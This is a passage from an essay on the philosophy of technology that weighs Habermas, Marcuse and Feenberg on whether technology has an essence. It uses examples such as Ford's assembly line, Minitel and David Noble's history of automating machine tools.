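Habermas holds that technical action has the same structure in every period, so it cannot on its own explain what is modern, and he does not claim that it can. In his account, people in traditional societies improved their farming, crafts and administration, but never by enough to threaten the myths and religions that justified their rulers' authority. As a rough measure of this limit, he states that until about three hundred years ago no large society produced more than the equivalent of 200 dollars per person a year.

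Capitalism removed this limit because it was the first economic system to make growth a permanent part of its institutions. Firms now always had a reason to introduce new techniques. Calculation of means and ends spread from the workplace to transport, private law and government offices, and then to the army, schools, health care and even the family.

Habermas meets the test well because he names a cause for the change of degree, and it is close to the one Feenberg gives, the capitalist enterprise. He also explains why capitalist and communist machines are similar, which Feenberg found awkward. Capitalism created industry, but other societies could then detach it from private capital and run it by different means. Habermas also avoids Heidegger's difficulty about the date of modern physics, because he thinks science did little to speed up technical development before the late nineteenth century.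 Until then it mainly supplied a mechanical picture of the world, which helped philosophers attack the old justifications of authority.

The essence of technical action therefore has a smaller role in this history than the label "essentialist" suggests, since it only describes what spread, and capitalism explains why. Feenberg objects that Habermas assumes technical action stayed the same as it spread. On Habermas's account, the differentiation that Weber described lets us see technical action as it always was. Feenberg replies that industry also changed technical action itself. When factories replaced craft workshops, productivity rose rapidly, which is a change of degree. But product design, management and working life changed in kind, and he counts these as part of industrial technique, not just its social surroundings.

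### Money, power and the missing machines

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas turned his distinction between types of action into a theory of modern institutions. People in modern societies coordinate much of what they do through money and administrative power, which he calls media. A shopper and a grocer, for instance, need to agree only on the price. Habermas uses "system" for the institutions in which people coordinate mostly through these media, and "lifeworld" for the everyday sphere in which they have to reach an understanding with one another.

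Habermas thinks a modern society needs to coordinate people's actions both through money and power and through discussion. He considers the typical harm of modernity to be the colonisation of the lifeworld, in which money and power take over where people ought to be talking. Welfare and family law can have this effect when officials apply rules to matters that a family would otherwise discuss, and its members come to mistrust one another. His remedy is to keep money and power within bounds. He criticises Weber for treating the growth of technical control as the whole of rationalisation, and argues that capitalism held back an equally rational development of moral and political life.

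The relation to nature that Marcuse proposes has no place in this programme. A chart in the book combines three attitudes with the worlds of things, society and inner experience. The attitudes are treating something as an object, as a matter of obligation or as an occasion for feeling. Habermas crosses out the combinations that he thinks cannot build on past achievements as science does, including a moral attitude towards the world of things. He later said that he had meant the chart mainly to explain Weber, though he went on using it for his own views. According to Feenberg, the philosopher Steven Vogel objects that the chart omits buildings. People argue in moral terms about what to build and how, and they can do so at least as rationally as they argue about art.

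Technology almost disappears from Habermas's later theory. Feenberg notes that the index of *The Theory of Communicative Action* does not contain the word. He thinks technology belongs beside money and power, because it too coordinates people without discussion. Drivers on a busy road rarely speak to one another, and anyone who drives on the wrong side risks a crash, much as anyone who disobeys an order risks a penalty. Technology can also intrude on the lifeworld. In the 1930s and 1940s doctors discouraged breastfeeding in the mistaken belief that formula was healthier. The use of formula in countries without clean water then spread diarrhoea among infants, who needed medical treatment.

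Habermas could accept this objection fairly easily, since Feenberg himself says that adding a third medium leaves the theory's framework intact. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, points out that Habermas later returned to the omitted subject in *The Future of Human Nature*, where he discussed prenatal genetic engineering and its threat to human autonomy.

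Feenberg also accuses Habermas of treating an analytic distinction as a real one. An analytic distinction separates aspects of a thing that always occur together, such as the shape and colour of a plate. Habermas says the distinction between system and lifeworld is only analytic, and in 1968 he had already allowed that family life involves many practical tasks and skills. But Feenberg thinks he ends up treating the state as purely system and the family as purely lifeworld, which makes it easy to overlook the housework in a family and the conversation in a factory. The philosopher Nancy Fraser has also argued that such abstract categories hide the different roles of men and women in both places.

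Feenberg wants to keep the distinction. He agrees that markets and bureaucracies differ from families in the kind of coordination that predominates, and he thinks nobody could describe modernisation without some such contrast. But he rejects the idea that the system runs on a neutral rationality.

In Habermas's account, a machine's design raises no question of principle as long as the machine stays in its proper place. He could agree that engineers should design a power station differently to protect a river, but he would add that technology remains essentially the same. Feenberg objects that this reduces differences of design to a minor sociological matter. Within his theory, Habermas can say that a hospital ward has too much technology, but not that it has the wrong kind.

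In an early essay, Habermas argued that science cannot choose between two technologies that do the same job, so people must choose by their values. In the 1968 essay, he also wrote that "social interests still determine the direction, functions, and pace of technical progress". Feenberg finds this inconsistent with Habermas's view of technology as a project of the whole species, though he adds that Habermas could no doubt resolve the inconsistency. One way would be to say that all human beings have an interest in controlling their surroundings, while particular groups decide what to control and who bears the burden.

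### What an abstraction can prove

The best defence of Habermas is that an abstraction can be valid without describing any actual device. The law of the lever holds for crowbars and seesaws even though it omits what they are for. Habermas can likewise say that technical action always aims at success, while admitting that every actual technology contains much else. Feenberg quotes the philosopher Thomas McCarthy's summary of this view, which is that the historical forms of science and technology vary with institutions, but their basic logic comes from the nature of action that aims at a result.

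Feenberg considers a version of this defence in which Habermas compares technical principles with moral ones, which are not made wrong by being applied badly. Feenberg replies that moral principles can be used to correct their own misuse in a way that technical principles cannot. An official who applies the rules of fairness only to people he likes is being unfair. But a manager who installs a machine that makes a job more painful and raises the return on capital does not violate the principle of efficiency.

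This is a good reason not to judge technology by efficiency alone, and Habermas would agree, since he wants citizens to discuss such matters. But the reply does not show that his general concept of technical action is mistaken.

Feenberg makes a better argument about what that concept implies. Technical action aims at success, but it need not disregard the thing it acts on. A surgeon treats a patient's body as a mechanism, but does so for the patient's own good. Concluding that technology can never respect nature requires adding something to the definition, probably drawn from how industry has behaved so far. Habermas had accused Weber of a very similar mistake, treating one historical form of rationality as rationality in general.

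Marcuse is more vulnerable to the defence because he never said which facts a new science would establish or what a new kind of machine would look like. Habermas also found passages in *One-Dimensional Man* that take the opposite view. In one, Marcuse allows that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist government equally well, though he adds that technology shapes a whole culture once it becomes the general form of production. Marcuse (1941) had earlier treated technique as politically neutral in itself.

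The sociologist Ben Agger defended the idea of a new science and argued that Marcuse was closer to Marx than Habermas was. Even if Agger is right, his argument doesn't supply the missing example. Feenberg generally prefers Marcuse but gives up this part of Marcuse's theory. He doubts that anyone needs a new science to build as Wright did, and thinks people could gradually reform existing technical principles and apply them differently.

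Oraldi sensibly distinguishes technology from technical rationality and argues that Habermas was mistaken to equate them. On this view, technology can be a permanent human activity without being neutral. There is one technical rationality, in the thin sense of acting on things to get a result, but many possible technologies. Feenberg would add that engineers rely on disciplines as well as on this bare aim. He thinks critics should examine those disciplines, because each includes assumptions about what to measure and whose purposes matter.

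### The assembly line

In 1913 Ford began assembling the Model T on a moving line at Highland Park, Michigan. The time needed to assemble a chassis fell from more than twelve hours to about an hour and a half. Each worker repeated a small task as the cars went past. Marcuse mentions the assembly line as an example but does not criticise any particular design, so the following table applies the two theories to Ford's line rather than reporting what either man said about it.

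| Feature | On Habermas's theory | On Marcuse's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Workers act on parts to get a finished car | Necessary to technical action as such | Also necessary, but a free society would take more account of what people and materials could become |
| Some parts must go on before others | Necessary for a car of that design | Necessary for a car of that design |
| Managers set the pace through the conveyor | Not necessary, since social interests influence how people use technology | Necessary only under class rule |
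| Each worker repeats one short task | Not necessary, for the same reason | Necessary only under class rule |

Neither theory makes the conveyor's speed or the short task part of the nature of technology, so the two disagree less about necessity than we might expect. Habermas could fit the conveyor into Gehlen's sequence. It spares the worker's legs by bringing the car to him, and it sets when he starts the next job, which he used to decide with his brain. But the worker may not welcome this second kind of relief. The subject of Gehlen's sequence is the human species, so the sequence does not distinguish a worker who hands over a task from one who loses control of it to a manager.

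Habermas and Marcuse differ more over what kind of complaint the worker can make. On Habermas's later theory, a factory belongs to the system, where it is normal for wages and orders to coordinate people. The worker could object if schools began to run like assembly lines, or if managers used technical excuses to prevent a public debate about working conditions, but not to the assembly line as a piece of technology. For Marcuse, the design itself is at fault, because its supposed rationality depends on some people owning the factory and others working in it.

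Marcuse's verdict is a claim of conditional necessity, so it needs an explanation of how the condition produces the design. *Critical Constructivism*, an essay on Feenberg's approach, finds one in Marx, who described capitalists as facing both market pressure and resistance from workers. Skilled workers can demand higher pay and are hard to replace, so a firm that has to compete on price has a reason to divide their jobs into tasks that anyone can learn quickly, even if its owners have nothing against skill.

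The assembly line also helps show how much of Marcuse's claim about science is believable. Managers in Ford's day used time-and-motion studies to record how many seconds each movement took. Researchers working for the employees might instead have measured fatigue or how much people learned on the job. Their discipline would have had different concepts and found different facts, as Marcuse predicted. But there is no reason to think steel would melt at a different temperature in a free society, so his prediction is much more plausible for the study of work than for metallurgy.

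In 1989 Volvo opened a plant in Uddevalla, Sweden, where small teams assembled whole cars that stayed in one place. The company closed the plant in 1993, when sales were poor, and researchers disagreed about whether it had been as productive as a good assembly line. But the teams produced working cars, so cars can be made without a conveyor or tasks that last only a minute or two. Whether a firm can stay in business making cars this way depends on such things as wages, its competitors and how easily it can find people willing to work on a line.

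## Feenberg: a definition of technology that includes its history

Feenberg answers Heidegger and Habermas by keeping the idea that technology has an essence but including in it much that they treated as outside influence. Many sociologists in effect deny that technology has an essence by studying one device at a time, but Feenberg thinks they then have little to say about why modern societies differ from earlier ones.

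Feenberg thinks a definition of technology should include the matters that every society has to settle, and history then shows how each society settled them. Word order in language is a rough comparison. Speakers of any language have to put their words in some order, but English speakers usually put the verb before its object and Japanese speakers put it after. A linguist who described only what all languages share would mention that words have an order but omit the orders that speakers of each language use.

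He therefore defines technology on two levels. In primary instrumentalisation, people isolate and simplify something so that they can use it. In secondary instrumentalisation, they fit the result into a natural and social setting. Each level has four parts, which he calls moments, and each primary moment has a secondary counterpart.

| Primary moment | Secondary counterpart |
|---|---|
| Decontextualisation: separating a thing from the place where people find it | Systematisation: combining it with other parts and fitting it to its natural surroundings |
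| Reduction: keeping only its useful qualities | Mediation: giving it ethical and aesthetic qualities |
| Autonomisation: protecting the user from the effects of the action | Vocation: the way a person's work shapes that person |
| Positioning: using a thing's own tendencies to get a result | Initiative: what people under technical control do of their own accord |

### A wheelbarrow and a hunter

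To make a wheel from a tree trunk, someone has to take the trunk's roundness out of the forest, which is decontextualisation. The trunk was also a habitat, a source of shade and a living tree, but reduction leaves these out because they don't matter to a wheel. A wheel is not much use alone, so systematisation joins it to a handle and a container to make a wheelbarrow, and in Feenberg's example a coat of paint then protects the barrow from rust. We could add that the colour of the paint belongs to mediation, as do the arrow-maker's ritual reasons for choosing a feather. Feenberg thinks modern firms mostly substitute packaging for mediation.

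Feenberg explains positioning by quoting Francis Bacon's remark that we must obey nature in order to command it. A wheelbarrow works with gravity by putting the load close to the wheel, so that the ground carries much of the weight. Similarly, managers cannot operate workers like machines, but they can arrange matters so that the workers do what the firm wants. Initiative covers what the workers do for themselves, such as cooperating without orders or using a device for something its maker never intended, like mixing cement in a wheelbarrow.

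Feenberg illustrates the remaining pair, autonomisation and vocation, with the example of a hunter. When he shoots a rabbit, it dies and he feels only a slight pressure on his shoulder. Between two people, a rude remark usually gets a rude reply, but the rifle lets the hunter act on the rabbit with very little effect on himself. This is autonomisation. But if he hunts for a living, he gradually acquires a hunter's attitudes and habits, and this change in him is vocation. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg adds that some effects, such as pollution, return only later.

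Feenberg bases decontextualisation and reduction on Heidegger's account of enframing, and autonomisation and positioning on Habermas's account of money and power. He thinks the two philosophers together describe the primary level well but mistakenly leave out the secondary level.

### Different weights in different periods

Feenberg finds primary instrumentalisation in every society. Periods differ in how people combine the eight moments and how much weight they give each. Systematisation matters more in a modern society, where an electricity grid has to coordinate thousands of devices. Traditional tools depended less on one another and often suited their natural surroundings better. Vocation was central to technical life until managers adopted the methods of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, who broke jobs into timed movements and told workers how to perform them. Medicine is one of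 the few occupations in which people still speak of a vocation.

This meets the test by periods in much the same way as Habermas's theory, and Feenberg again gives capitalism as the cause. According to *Critical Constructivism*, dividing a craft into simple tasks makes labour cheaper, but it also lets the machine set the pace for workers who have no stake in the firm and deprives them of the knowledge they would need to challenge the owner's control. Vocation and initiative interfere with such a system, so owners favoured designs that left little room for them.

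People who grew up among these machines, including philosophers, then mistook the narrow form for technology itself. Feenberg thinks the prestige of engineering encouraged this mistake, and he compares engineers with economists. Marx treated the length of the working day as the result of a political struggle, whereas modern economists take it as given and study what happens in the market afterwards. This is a reasonable way to do economics, but it does not show that real markets are free of politics. Engineers likewise have good reason to study the inner workings of a machine apart from its social setting, but philosophers were wrong to conclude that the machine has no social content.

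Communist countries are a problem for this explanation, since their factories were so similar to capitalist ones. *Critical Constructivism* answers that the Soviets never developed an independent technology. They imported Western machines and management methods, and capitalist priorities came with them. There is good evidence of these imports. In 1929, for example, the Soviet government contracted with Ford for help building a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. But the imports explain only where the designs came from, not what Soviet engineers would have built on their own or why a workers' state accepted Ford's methods so readily.

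Feenberg partly answers the second question by drawing on Marx. When people work together on a large scale, someone has to coordinate them. This is a conditional necessity, and it held in Soviet factories too. But the coordinator need not rule from above. Workers could choose the coordinator themselves, or skilled people could keep much of their independence and have a formal right to be consulted, as teachers in many schools once did. Feenberg uses "operational autonomy" to mean managers' freedom to make technical decisions without answering to the people those decisions affect. Soviet managers had a good deal of this freedom with respect to their workers, so they had their own reasons to keep the imported designs.

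### Technical codes

A technical code is a standard way of designing something that meets both a technical requirement and a social one. Once people are used to a code, they tend to see only the technical requirement. Feenberg gives the example of pavements too narrow for wheelchairs. The width in a road engineer's manual looks like a plain measurement, but whoever chose it was thinking of pedestrians who could walk, perhaps without meaning any harm.

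Feenberg thinks we can infer a society's assumptions from its designs, much as we can estimate how tall people once were from their chairs and tables. In a note on the wheelbarrow, he says that the Aztecs made toy wheelbarrows but did not use wheels for transport. Archaeologists have found wheeled animal figures rather than wheelbarrows, mostly from before the Aztecs, and they disagree about whether the figures were toys. Feenberg's point holds anyway, because people who knew how to make a wheel and axle still had to decide what to use them for.

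Codes can change when people who had no part in the design complain about it. *Critical Constructivism* describes how residents of Flint, Michigan, noticed the colour and smell of their tap water, and a scientist who tested it found lead. The scientist's instruments identified lead as an element with a certain atomic weight, while the residents saw it as a threat to their children's brains and a sign of racial discrimination. Ideas such as health let the two sides communicate, because residents can base demands on them and engineers can turn those demands into specifications. Feenberg says that many procedures engineers now follow began as demands by environmental protesters, and that most people have forgotten this.

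Feenberg now calls this theory critical constructivism. Constructivists study how social groups influence the design of devices when technical requirements leave several options open. Feenberg accepts their approach but thinks they say too little about why some groups have so much more power than others, so he adds the criticism of modern rationality that he learned from Marcuse. He thinks engineers' decisions can be rational and still favour their employers, since an engineer can reason well about a problem that someone else has chosen.

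### A house that faces the sun

A common objection to building values into technology is that it makes people poorer, because a society that insists on beautiful and fair machines will have fewer goods than one that cares only about efficiency. Feenberg admits that this often happens when people impose a value from outside, such as by making a firm add a filter to a chimney. But he thinks designers can sometimes avoid the loss, and he uses an idea from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon to explain how.

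In 1958 Simondon described concretisation, a process in which designers combine several functions in one structure. A car's metal skin keeps out the weather and reduces air drag. The base of a light bulb seals the bulb and fits a standard socket. In Simondon's terms, a design with a separate part for each function is more abstract, and one whose parts each serve several functions is more concrete.

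Feenberg's main example is an energy-efficient house. The builder of an ordinary house may put in windows for light and a boiler for heat without considering where the sun is. The architect of an energy-efficient house places the windows so that the sun helps heat the rooms. The windows then provide both light and heat, and the direction of the sunlight becomes almost a part of the heating system. Such a house will appeal both to people who care about the environment and to people who only want a smaller heating bill.

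This matters to Feenberg's argument because Habermas and Heidegger say that technical and ethical concerns have separated in modern society. If designers can bring them together in a single device without giving up modern engineering, the separation is not a permanent feature of modern life. We can still distinguish the house's ethical purpose from its technical one, but we cannot point to a part that serves only one of them.

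Not every conflict has a solution of this kind. A house shaded by a hill will need another source of heat wherever the architect places the windows. *Critical Constructivism* gives the electric car as an example of a design that satisfies both environmentalists and commuters, but electric cars do little for people who wanted fewer cars on their street.

Concretisation also doesn't favour good purposes over bad ones. A social network whose every feature both entertains users and collects data about them for advertisers is a very concrete design. Feenberg regards such surveillance as a serious harm, so he needs another way to tell good designs from bad. He says the standards come from people's resistance when a technology damages something they value. But people have also resisted vaccines, as he acknowledges in *Critical Constructivism*. He adds there that a public challenge to experts must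 uncover a real problem that someone could solve. This condition is sensible, but it means that resistance alone doesn't show that a design is bad.

### Is the primary level the old essence?

Feenberg's primary level looks much like the essence he set out to replace. It has the same features in every society, and he took them from the philosophers he calls essentialists. Kirkpatrick's book on Feenberg, *Technical politics* (2020), quotes the philosopher David Stump, who admires Feenberg for including a social dimension in the philosophy of technology but says that he "keeps the general analytic framework that essentialism makes available while rejecting essentialism".

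Keeping the framework is not in itself a fault, because Feenberg never objected to the idea of a core of common traits. He explains modern technology by the changing weight of the moments and by capitalism, not by the primary level alone, so he is not an essentialist by his own definition.

A better objection concerns how Feenberg describes the core. He calls the primary moments "reifying". To reify something is to treat it as a fixed thing when it depends on human relations, as people do when they think of a price as a property of the goods. Feenberg also says that modern societies in particular reify technology. Kirkpatrick points out that, on this account, modern people take a reified view of an activity that already reifies its objects. He finds this "doubling of reification" confusing and thinks it is a sign that something is wrong with the theory. If making a wheel from a tree is already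 a kind of distortion, then some of the fault lies with technology itself and not with capitalism.

Feenberg later replied that the two levels are not separate processes. In *Critical Constructivism*, he gives the example of making lumber. A social purpose guides the work from the start, even in cutting down a tree and stripping off its bark, which look like purely primary operations. The loggers choose certain trees, and the sawmill cuts boards of a certain width, because builders and building laws require them. On this view, nobody ever carries out a primary instrumentalisation by itself. Feenberg still says that the primary operations have a "violent potential", but he denies that they make sense on their own.

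Feenberg also admits he was partly to blame for the confusion. In early versions he wrote that capitalism eliminated secondary instrumentalisations, which implied that the primary level could exist without them. He now says that capitalism replaced many traditional ones with new ones. Many readers thought that "primary" meant "first in time", so in *Technosystem* (2017) he renamed the levels causal functionalisation and cultural functionalisation.

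This reply answers the charge that the primary level is a pure essence hidden inside every device, but it weakens Feenberg's criticism of capitalism. He can no longer say that capitalist technology is narrow because it has too little of the secondary level. Ford's assembly line had a great deal of it, including a system of parts, a way of life for its workers and a meaning for the people who bought the cars. Feenberg would have to argue that these were worse than the ones they replaced and say for whom, which is harder and has to be done case by case.

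### Whose historical essence?

Thomson's claim that Feenberg took his model of a historical essence from Heidegger is hard to settle, because the idea has several possible sources. Feenberg says his approach resembles a model of Habermas's, in which different modern societies emphasise different forms of rationality. Feenberg extends this idea to technology. Kirkpatrick notes that Theodor Adorno, a colleague of Marcuse's in the Frankfurt School, also distinguished the historical essence of technological rationality from anything permanent.

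Even if Thomson is right about the source, the two conceptions are quite different. The essence of technology, as Feenberg defines it, has a core that stays the same throughout history and other features that people change whenever they redesign something. No part of Heidegger's essence has to last, so in one way it is more historical than Feenberg's. Feenberg's is more useful for working out what people could change.

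Feenberg thinks that many local changes in design could eventually add up to a different civilisation, whereas Thomson thinks that redistributing power would not be enough for a deeper change. Kirkpatrick generally defends Feenberg against Thomson, but replies that local changes need never add up to a different civilisation.

### What would count against it

It is hard to see what evidence could refute Feenberg's two-level theory, because any good or bad effect of a device fits somewhere in the table. Suppose a new machine makes a job duller. Feenberg can say that the firm has suppressed vocation in favour of control. If the machine makes the job more interesting, he can say that its designers have restored vocation.

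Feenberg could reply that this is what a definition is for. *Critical Constructivism* presents the two levels as a general framework for understanding how technology is social, and a framework does not make predictions. The eight moments are therefore more like a list of questions to ask about a device. Such a list can be unhelpful but not false, and this one seems fairly helpful. A historian of the steam engine who used it would ask, for example, what happened to the skills of the people who worked with the engine.

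But Feenberg also makes claims that could be false. He says that capitalism gave modern technology its narrow form, which we can test by looking for the same form in societies without capitalism. Soviet factories are the obvious test, but Feenberg explains their similarity to Western ones by saying that the Soviets merely copied the West. If they did, their factories cannot show what form technology takes without capitalism, and his claim is shielded from the best evidence against it.

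The British navy's dockyard at Portsmouth may be a more useful case. In the first years of the nineteenth century, the navy installed machines there to make pulley blocks, which sailing ships needed in very large numbers. By the usual estimate, ten unskilled men could then do the work of 110 skilled ones. The navy was at war with France and did not sell its blocks for profit, yet it replaced craft skill with machinery a century before Ford's assembly line. The immediate pressure came from war and the cost of supplying a fleet, although Feenberg could fairly reply that Britain was already a capitalist country and that the navy had previously bought its blocks from private contractors. The case suggests that the pursuit of profit is not the only cause, and that any large organisation may do the same if it needs a lot of output and does not have to answer to its workers. Feenberg's idea of operational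 autonomy fits this better than his references to capitalism do.

### Where harm does not look cold

The Frankfurt School thinkers Adorno, Max Horkheimer and Marcuse all associated modern technology with a cold kind of reason that measures and controls things and drains them of meaning. Feenberg rejects their view that this kind of reason belongs to technology as such. Kirkpatrick's main complaint is that Feenberg still keeps some of their negative ideas and presents them as facts about technology under capitalism.

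Kirkpatrick does not think this makes Feenberg an essentialist, and he says that critics who accuse Feenberg of wavering have misread him. But he thinks the inheritance limits what Feenberg notices. Feenberg looks for harm mainly where designers think only about efficiency and the result gives managers more control. However, a purely functional machine may do nothing but good, and a pleasant, attractive app may be harmful because it manipulates its users.

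His clearest example is the Mosquito, a device that some British property owners have used to drive away teenagers. It makes an unpleasant high-pitched sound that older people generally cannot hear. Feenberg's theory of formal bias applies when people design a system with apparently neutral aims but its social setting makes it unfair. The Mosquito doesn't fit, because its makers aimed it at a particular group from the start. Feenberg thinks that such prejudice leads to inefficient technology, but the Mosquito works well enough. Kirkpatrick also doubts that it gives anyone more power in a meaningful sense. That doubt seems less convincing, since a shopkeeper who can clear the pavement outside has gained some control over it.

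Kirkpatrick adds that many employers now expect people to manage themselves and even to find their jobs exciting, so the old picture of a manager telling an unskilled worker what to do no longer describes every workplace. *Critical Constructivism* answers criticisms of this kind without naming the critics. Feenberg says his argument never depended on the assembly line alone and concerns a general pattern of development that concentrates power in a managerial elite. His examples include online platforms. Many people enjoy using them, but a few companies control their design and have used that control to harvest personal data.

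He also says that the argument applies to any group that, like workers, has no direct say in the decisions that affect it. Teenagers outside a shop are such a group, so this wider argument can explain what is wrong with the Mosquito. But the argument no longer depends on anyone having a cold or neutral attitude. The teenagers would have the same complaint whether the shopkeeper had calculated his losses from shoplifting or simply disliked young people. This supports Kirkpatrick's view that Feenberg could drop this inherited part of his theory.

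## How design histories separate necessary features from choices

Feenberg's claim that modern technology could have taken another form depends on examples, because a historian can show that a feature is contingent only by finding a workable design without it. Showing that a feature is necessary requires an explanation of why no design without it could work.

The history of the steam engine includes both a design choice and a necessary feature. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, a jet of cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, so the cylinder had to be reheated on every stroke. In the 1760s James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel and kept the cylinder hot, which showed that steam power did not require this waste of heat. But in 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained why any engine that runs on heat, however well designed, needs something colder for the heat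 to flow to.

Contingency is usually easier to prove than necessity. Watt needed only one working engine to show that a feature of earlier engines was unnecessary, whereas a long run of failures proves little without an explanation like Carnot's. Inventors failed throughout the nineteenth century to build a practical powered aeroplane, for example, although no law of nature prevented it.

Both kinds of proof also depend on what "workable" means. It can mean that a design does the job, that somebody can afford it, or that a firm that adopts it can survive against its rivals. People who disagree about a design often use the word in different senses.

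### Several designs for one job, and several jobs for one design

Technical requirements alone usually leave several workable designs open, which philosophers call the underdetermination of design. In the late 1920s, for example, an American household could buy a refrigerator in which an electric motor compressed the coolant, or one in which a gas flame kept it circulating. Any refrigerator has to move heat out of the box, but both methods did this, so prices, advertising and the manufacturers' interests could all affect which kind people bought. Once a choice like this is standard, it can become what Feenberg calls a technical code.

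The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker added that people may also disagree about what a device is for, which they called interpretive flexibility. Their best-known example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle partly because it was dangerous, while many other people refused to ride it for the same reason. The air-filled tyre was first meant to reduce vibration, which did not bother racing cyclists much. They adopted the tyre only after cyclists using it started to win races.

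Underdetermination means that more than one design can usually serve a given purpose. Because of interpretive flexibility, people may also disagree about the purpose itself, so anyone who calls a feature necessary has to say what it is necessary for.

### Borgmann and the French Minitel

Albert Borgmann thinks modern devices follow a pattern he calls the device paradigm, in which a device supplies something people want and hides the work and surroundings that used to come with it. A wood stove stood in the middle of a room and somebody had to keep fetching wood for it, while a furnace delivers the same heat through vents that nobody notices. Borgmann objects that devices often replace what he calls focal things, which bring people together in activities they value for their own sake. For example, a family that can heat up a meal whenever anyone is hungry no longer has to eat together.

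The paradigm describes central heating well, perhaps because people install it to avoid carrying wood. Hiding the work would then be necessary for that purpose but not for heating in general, since a family that enjoys a fire can still put in a stove.

Borgmann applied the same criticism to email and the internet, which he called "hyperintelligence". He thought that people who meet through a network become experiences that others can turn on and off, and that they reach more people but are less involved with each of them. Feenberg quotes him as saying that "their attention is roving and vacuous".

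Feenberg replies with the history of Teletel, the French network better known by the name of its terminal, the Minitel. Its engineers designed it to distribute data. The French telephone service lent subscribers the terminals for free, and people could use them to look up telephone numbers or train times. But in 1982 users of Gretel, an information service in Strasbourg, began using its technical help facility to chat with one another, and the operators soon made chat a regular service. Other services copied it, and Teletel became what Feenberg calls the world's first and largest electronic singles bar. The internet changed in a similar way, from a means of sharing data and computing power into a medium for conversation.

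Computer networks are a good example of interpretive flexibility. The engineers who built them thought their purpose was to distribute information, while users saw them as a way to meet people. Later designs incorporated the users' view, so carrying only data was a contingent feature of the networks.

Whether the history refutes Borgmann is less clear. He said that networks make contact between people shallow, not that they could carry only data, and a singles bar full of strangers whom one can switch off at any moment fits his description rather well.

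Feenberg has better evidence from an online discussion group for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. When he studied it in 1995, about 500 patients and carers read the messages and a few dozen wrote them. They discussed dependency, sex and dying more frankly than they might have face to face. They also drew up a list of priorities and presented it to the American ALS society. If Borgmann meant that contact through a network must be shallow, this group is a counterexample.

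He could fall back on the weaker claim that networks usually make contact shallow. No single case, including this discussion group, can refute a claim about how often something happens. To test it, we would need to compare similar people with and without the network. Feenberg sensibly warns that in such comparisons we tend to remember in-person conversation at its best and judge online conversation by transcripts of its worst. For many of the patients, the alternative to typing was also not meeting at all.

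### Two ways to automate a machine tool

*Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), by the historian David Noble, is the most detailed study of a rejected design. It looks at machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal into parts. A skilled machinist traditionally guided the tool with cranks and levers. Car factories could automate with machines that each made one part in huge numbers, but machine tools mostly produced small batches of many different parts. The problem was to automate them without losing this versatility.

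In 1946 and 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a way to automate machine tools. A machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape then produced identical parts automatically, but the method still relied on the machinist's skill.

Numerical control worked from the engineer's drawing. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the cutting tool's path along as many as five axes, and broke that path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions, so nobody had to make the part by hand first. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine three years later.

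Managers at the large firms preferred numerical control, and some told Noble why. A consulting engineer at General Electric who had worked on both systems explained that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control gave that control to management. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." These firms had reason to think about control, because machinists often limited their output, partly for fear that management would cut their rates if they worked faster, and in 1946 they had led the biggest strike in General Electric's history.

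The workers' preference is harder to document because few of them saw both systems. But Noble cites a 1968 study of British factories that found machinists kept their pay scale and their control over the work only where the firm used record-playback or a similar system that the machinists could set up themselves.

Record-playback was a workable alternative to numerical control, at least for many parts. Noble reports that it could also hold a tolerance of a thousandth of an inch, and that machinists could correct mistakes while making the recording. Automatic machining therefore did not require firms to take control of the instructions away from machinists.

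Noble concedes that numerical control could cut shapes that no machinist could record. The air force wanted complex parts that needed four or five axes, often in difficult materials, which neither record-playback nor manual methods could make. According to an engineering article of the time, ASME's *Vault // 1958* (1958), supersonic aircraft and missiles had to be light and very strong, so aircraft makers wanted to cut whole sections from single pieces of metal instead of riveting smaller ones together. Given that aim and the technology of the 1950s, something like numerical control was a conditional necessity.

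This reply correctly shows that someone had to calculate the instructions for a complicated wing section, but not that the programmer and the machine operator had to be different people. Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators could not do their own programming, since much of it was fairly simple. The managers first said that the operators would not know how to set the speeds, and then that the operators could not understand the programming language. Noble pointed out that operators already adjusted speeds on ordinary machines and could often read the tapes. One of the managers finally admitted that they did not want the operators to do the programming.

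Some firms did let operators program their machines. At a weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators learned to program and routinely changed the programs themselves. In an exchange of letters about Noble's work in *The New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tool company, wrote that large aerospace firms had less than 10 per cent of the installed machines. He said numerical control was mainly a tool for small workshops, where it increased workers' skills. In the same exchange, James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book *Forces of Production* (1984), praised its history but doubted its suggestion that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers. If Kuttner was right, the loss of skill that Noble described came from how large firms organised the work, which supports Noble's view that it was a choice.

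The programming language is a clearer example of a contingent feature. The air force promoted a very general language called APT, which could describe five-axis work but needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Several aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited their needs, and their staff resisted APT until senior managers imposed it to protect the companies' military contracts. According to Noble, the new standard held back simpler languages for a decade and kept many small firms out.

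It is hard to say how much the wish for control affected the decision against record-playback. Noble lists other reasons, including a larger expected saving on the fixtures that held each part in place and at least $62 million of military funding between 1949 and 1959. He says he emphasises control because other accounts leave it out. He found that firms rarely checked whether a new machine had paid for itself, so most of the figures that might settle the question do not exist.

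Historians disagreed about the book. *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, reports that one reviewer predicted it would become a classic, while David Brody, a historian of labour, called its approach dogmatic and found a gap between what the military wanted and what industry wanted. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations. Perhaps the most useful criticism came from the business historian Alfred Chandler, who had said in a review of Noble's previous book that it did not separate what a technology requires to operate from what capitalism requires. We can partly separate the two for machine tools. Calculating the path of the cut is a technical requirement for complicated parts, while keeping operators away from the programs is a requirement of capitalism, although Soviet managers might have wanted it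 too.

### Technologies that need a certain kind of authority

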